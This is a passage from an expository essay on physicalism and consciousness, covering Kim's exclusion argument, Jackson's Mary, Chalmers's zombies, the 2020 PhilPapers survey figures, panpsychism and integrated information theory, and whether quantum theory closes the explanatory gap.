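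But a physicalist who gives up on explanation needs another reason to think that the physical facts determine consciousness. Correlations are not enough, since dualists accept those too. William James wrote in 1890 that "no glimmer of explanation" was in sight, and Kim observes that adding more correlations does not provide an explanation. Physicalists usually rely instead on the argument from the causes of bodily movements, which Kim used against many of his fellow physicalists.

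### Kim's exclusion argument

Non-reductive physicalists hold that the physical facts fix the mental ones, but that mental states are not identical with physical states. Kim thought that this left the mind with nothing to do:

1. Anna's thirst causes her hand to reach for a cup.
2. The movement has a sufficient physical cause at that time, an event in her brain.
3. Her thirst is not identical with any physical event.
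4. If something has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing else at that time causes it, unless it has two genuinely separate causes.
5. Anna's movement does not have two genuinely separate causes.
6. Her thirst therefore does not cause the movement, although we began by assuming that it does.

Kim uses supervenience to argue that Anna's thirst cannot cause other mental events either, such as a memory of a café. If the memory depends wholly on the state of her brain, the thirst can produce the memory only by producing that state, and the same argument applies to that state.

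The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* classifies the replies by what each one denies. Epiphenomenalists deny that the thirst moves the hand, and they have to answer James's point that useful things tend to feel good. Strong emergentists deny that the movement has a sufficient physical cause, but they can accept everything else. Identity theorists say that the thirst is the brain event, so there is only one cause. Quantum chance does not help any of them, just as it did not help Eccles.

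Non-reductive physicalists deny the principle that a sufficient cause of an event excludes any other cause. The American philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but this doesn't show that the triangle's being red had no effect, because being scarlet is a way of being red. Thirst and the brain event may be related in the same way. The principle also rules out too many causes, because if only particles caused anything, eruptions would not bury towns and recessions would not close shops.

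Kim can reply that an eruption consists in movements of rock and gas, so it is not a rival to them. A non-reductive physicalist can say the same about thirst if Anna's being thirsty consists in what is going on in her brain. That reply is unavailable if thirst is a further thing that merely accompanies the brain event. The argument therefore seems to fail against functionalists and succeed against property dualists who accept closure. It does give a physicalist reason to say that each particular experience consists in a physical process, though not that each kind of experience is one kind of process.

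Kim thought that physicalism could account for beliefs and desires by defining them in terms of what they do. Closer To Truth, a series of programmes and essays on philosophy and science, records his later view that nobody can define felt qualities this way, which is why his physicalism was only "near enough".

### Mary's room

Felt qualities are the subject of the two best-known arguments against physicalism. Frank Jackson published his story about Mary in 1982. He reasoned as follows:

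1. Before Mary leaves her black-and-white room, she knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees something red, she learns a new fact, what it is like to see red.
3. That fact is therefore not a physical fact.
4. Physicalism is therefore false.

Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. In his version, someone tests her with a blue banana, and she sees the trick at once because she knows exactly how her nerves react to blue and to yellow. He thinks we underestimate how much she would know. Perhaps we do, but recognising blue from a known reaction is not obviously the same as having known beforehand how blue looks.

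Lewis and the philosopher Laurence Nemirow said that Mary gains abilities and no new fact. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it, just as someone who learns to swim can do something new without knowing any more about water. But Mary also seems to learn something that could be true or false. She can wonder whether red looks like this to Ben, and an ability cannot be right or wrong about Ben.

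A third reply, which the philosopher Brian Loar developed, is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Smart's example of Venus shows how this can happen. People who get up early call Venus the Morning Star, and people who stay up late call it the Evening Star. Someone can know that the Morning Star is a planet and later be surprised to learn that the Evening Star is one too. Mary already knew about a certain brain state from her textbooks. Now that she is in that state, she can also think of it as "this".

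Critics reply with Black's objection to Smart. The two names for Venus come with different properties, being visible at dawn and being visible at dusk. If Mary has a new way of thinking about her brain state, they argue, it should also involve a property, and the only candidate seems to be the felt one. Loar answered that her new concept picks out the state directly, with no second property in between. His reply keeps physicalism consistent but doesn't explain why the brain should have concepts like this that make physicalism look false, and physicalists are still trying to explain that.

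Jackson eventually rejected his own argument. He had accepted that felt qualities have no physical effects. If so, the look of red does not cause Mary to say "so that's what red is like", and she would have said it whether or not she had learned anything.

### Zombies

A zombie, in philosophers' sense, is a creature physically just like a human being but without any experience. Its speech and brain scans would match ours, as DeBrota and List (2026) explain in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*. Adrian Kent describes a whole zombie universe in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*. It starts in the same state as ours, follows the same laws and has the same random quantum events. Without that last condition, chance alone could make the two universes differ. David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form in 1996:

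1. We can coherently conceive of a universe that matches ours physically but contains no consciousness.
2. If we can coherently conceive of something, even on ideal reflection, it is possible.
3. If that universe is possible, the physical facts do not fix the facts about consciousness.
4. Physicalism is therefore false.

Functionalists often deny that we can really conceive of zombies. They hold that anything that winces, worries about its tooth and does everything else that pain makes people do is in pain, even if we seem to imagine otherwise. Someone who knew too little chemistry might likewise think they could imagine a glass of H₂O that contained no water. Kent disagrees, and finds it plain that his experiences do not follow from quantum theory or relativity. He reports that people in each camp tend to think the other has made an elementary mistake.

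Most physicalists who answer the zombie argument admit that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. Before anyone knew what water consists of, people could conceive of water without hydrogen, though this was impossible. They were conceiving of something else that looked and tasted like water. Kripke's point is that the same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Physicalists therefore usually appeal to Loar's special concepts, and say that zombies seem possible because we have two unconnected ways of thinking about one state.

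Frankish reversed the zombie argument. He asks us to conceive of a physical duplicate of our universe that contains nothing non-physical and in which people are conscious. If that is possible, then physical facts like ours are enough for consciousness. This universe and the zombie universe cannot both be possible, although many people find both easy to conceive. So conceiving of them does not tell us which is possible, unless one of them contains a hidden contradiction, and neither side has found one that convinces the other.

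### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed philosophers between 15 October and 16 November 2020. It invited 7,685, most of them at universities in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. The figures count both those who accept an answer and those who lean towards it.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mind | physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
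| Consciousness | functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Zombies | conceivable but impossible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4%, other 22.5% |
| Quantum mechanics | hidden variables 21.9%, many worlds 19.4%, collapse 17.1%, theories about knowledge 12.8%, other 32.0% |

About 1,000 people answered the question about consciousness, some with more than one answer. Only about one in eight favoured Place and Smart's view, so most physicalists evidently do not think they need it. Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021), a blog post on the results, adds that about three quarters of the non-physicalists were dualists and a quarter were panpsychists. Philosophers were also about three times as likely as the physicists in *Nature*'s survey to choose a theory like Bohm's,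 although only about 550 answered that question.

### Experience as the inside of matter

Some panpsychists say that they are the real materialists. They start from an idea that Bertrand Russell worked out in the 1920s and that Eddington used in his argument for mind-stuff. Physicists describe what matter does, but not what it is in itself. An electron has a negative charge, which means that it repels other electrons and attracts protons, and physicists define protons in turn by what they do. Russellian monists suggest that the electron's inner nature is experience, or something simpler from which experience arises.

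This would answer several arguments. Mary had learned only what matter does, so she still had something to learn. A zombie duplicates what our matter does but lacks its inner nature, so it is not a complete duplicate. And experience does not compete with physical causes in the way Kim describes, because experience itself does the causing.

The main difficulty for panpsychism is the combination problem, which William James raised in 1890. If every electron in Anna's brain has a faint experience of its own, it is unclear how this vast number of tiny minds adds up to hers. Some panpsychists try to explain the combination by the joint states of entangled systems. But Anna's brain is also entangled with the air around it and the light that has left it, so entanglement does not determine where her mind would end.

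The British philosopher Galen Strawson argued in 2006 that real materialism leads to panpsychism:

1. Everything that exists in space and time is physical.
2. Experience certainly exists, so it is physical.
3. Experience could not come from matter that is wholly without it.
4. Some of the basic constituents of matter therefore involve experience, and probably all of them do.

Liquids consist of molecules that are not liquid, but Strawson thinks we can see how this works, because molecules that slide past one another make up something that flows. He thinks nothing similar could link matter without experience to experience. Broad would have disagreed because he believed that basic laws connect the two, and functionalists disagree because they think the connection is like the one between molecules and liquids. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, and Place would have no objection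 to the first two.

Strawson's view counts as materialism if materialism means only that minds are material things. It fails Wilson's test for physicalism, which excludes anything fundamentally mental, and the survey suggests that most panpsychists do not consider themselves physicalists either. A monist who thinks that the inner nature of matter is not yet experience might pass the test, but nobody has said much about what such a nature is like. Strawson can use the word "materialism" his way, but La Mettrie and Lewis would still have disagreed with him about whether experience exists before brains do.

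### A scientific theory with disputed metaphysics

The same question arises about integrated information theory, from which Chalmers and McQueen took the quantity that resists superposition. Tononi, who founded the theory, starts from experience rather than the brain. Adam Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, list six axioms, including that every experience is specific, unified and structured. Tononi and his colleagues ask what a physical system must be like to match these axioms and derive the measure Φ from the answer.

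Barrett and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the strong version, an experience is identical with a certain structure of causes and effects, wherever that structure occurs. In the weak version, such measures only help to explain differences between conscious and unconscious states in particular experiments. The best evidence comes from studies in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into someone's brain and record the electrical response. In dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays near the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. In people who are awake, it spreads and varies. Doctors have used an index of this spread and variation to assess patients with brain injuries. The results support the weak version and some rival theories equally well.

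The strong version resembles Place's identity theory, and it also implies a kind of panpsychism, since small patches of matter everywhere would have some consciousness or something like it. Barrett and colleagues do not find this troubling. It need not trouble a materialist either, if a patch's experience consists in the way its parts affect one another, because something can be widespread without being fundamental. But if experience comes first, as the axioms suggest, and physical structure is only how an experience appears from outside, the theory is closer to idealism. The mathematics and the experimental results would be the same on both readings.

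Nobody can yet say exactly which physical facts the theory concerns. Barrett and colleagues point out that no one has computed Φ for any real physical system, and that it is not even well defined for one, because the theory applies to separate components that change in steps, whereas fundamental physics describes continuous fields.

Many researchers study consciousness without settling the metaphysics. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) want to assess whether AI systems could be conscious, and they ask only which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. They assume that experience supervenes on organisation, which a dualist can accept if laws of nature connect the two. Even so, their illustrative estimates for current language models range from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending largely on which features of organisation are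 thought to matter.

### Whether quantum theory changes any of this

Chalmers has a general reason to think that new physics will not close the gap:

1. Physical theories describe only structure and dynamics, which means how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes.
2. From structure and dynamics, we can deduce only more structure and dynamics.
3. Facts about experience are not merely facts about structure and dynamics.
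4. Nobody can therefore deduce the facts about experience from any physical theory.

Mary could learn all of quantum mechanics in her room, whether or not the theory includes particle positions or physical collapses. Even if she knew that a collapse in her microtubules accompanies the sight of red, she could still ask why seeing red feels like anything. Chalmers suspects that people connect quantum mechanics with consciousness because both are mysterious, and jokingly attributes this to a law of minimisation of mystery.

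Physicalists usually reject the premise about experience. Functionalists think that pain is a matter of structure and dynamics, and that it seems otherwise to us for reasons like those Loar gave. Daniel Stoljar instead attacks the first half of the argument. He thinks there may be kinds of physical facts we have not yet imagined, neither experiential nor merely structural, and that zombies seem possible only because we do not know these facts. Physicalists who accept special concepts can grant the whole argument, since its conclusion is about what we can deduce, not what the physical facts determine.

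Kent thinks that a complete description of nature will include consciousness as a fundamental phenomenon, somehow related to mass and electromagnetism, rather than derive it from matter. He takes seriously a proposal to look for departures from quantum theory on a quantum computer. Chalmers has made a similar comparison with James Clerk Maxwell, who added new basic properties to physics instead of explaining electromagnetism by Newton's mechanics. Discovering that consciousness is fundamental would be a major advance in physics, but it would refute physicalism in Wilson's sense.

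Quantum theory could matter most to Kim's argument, which relies on the causal closure of physics and would fail if the dualist version of Chalmers and McQueen's model were true. It would not affect the stories about Mary and the zombies, because neither depends on which physical theory is true.

DeBrota and List argue that quantum mechanics and consciousness both challenge the assumption that reality is a single world whose facts are the same from every point of view, though they do not think that either explains the other. While List was writing, he was looking at a beige screen. "List is looking at a beige screen" was true for everyone, but "I am looking at a beige screen" was true only from his point of view. If the second sentence states a fact of its own, then a dualist who adds felt qualities to the world's contents leaves that fact out, just as a physicalist does.

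Most analytic philosophers answer that these are two ways of stating one fact. "It is raining here" is true in one town and false in the next, but weather does not require facts that exist only from certain places. The parallel with quantum theory is also imperfect, because in relational quantum mechanics an atom can be spin up relative to a stone, whereas the fact that I am looking at a beige screen requires somebody who is looking.
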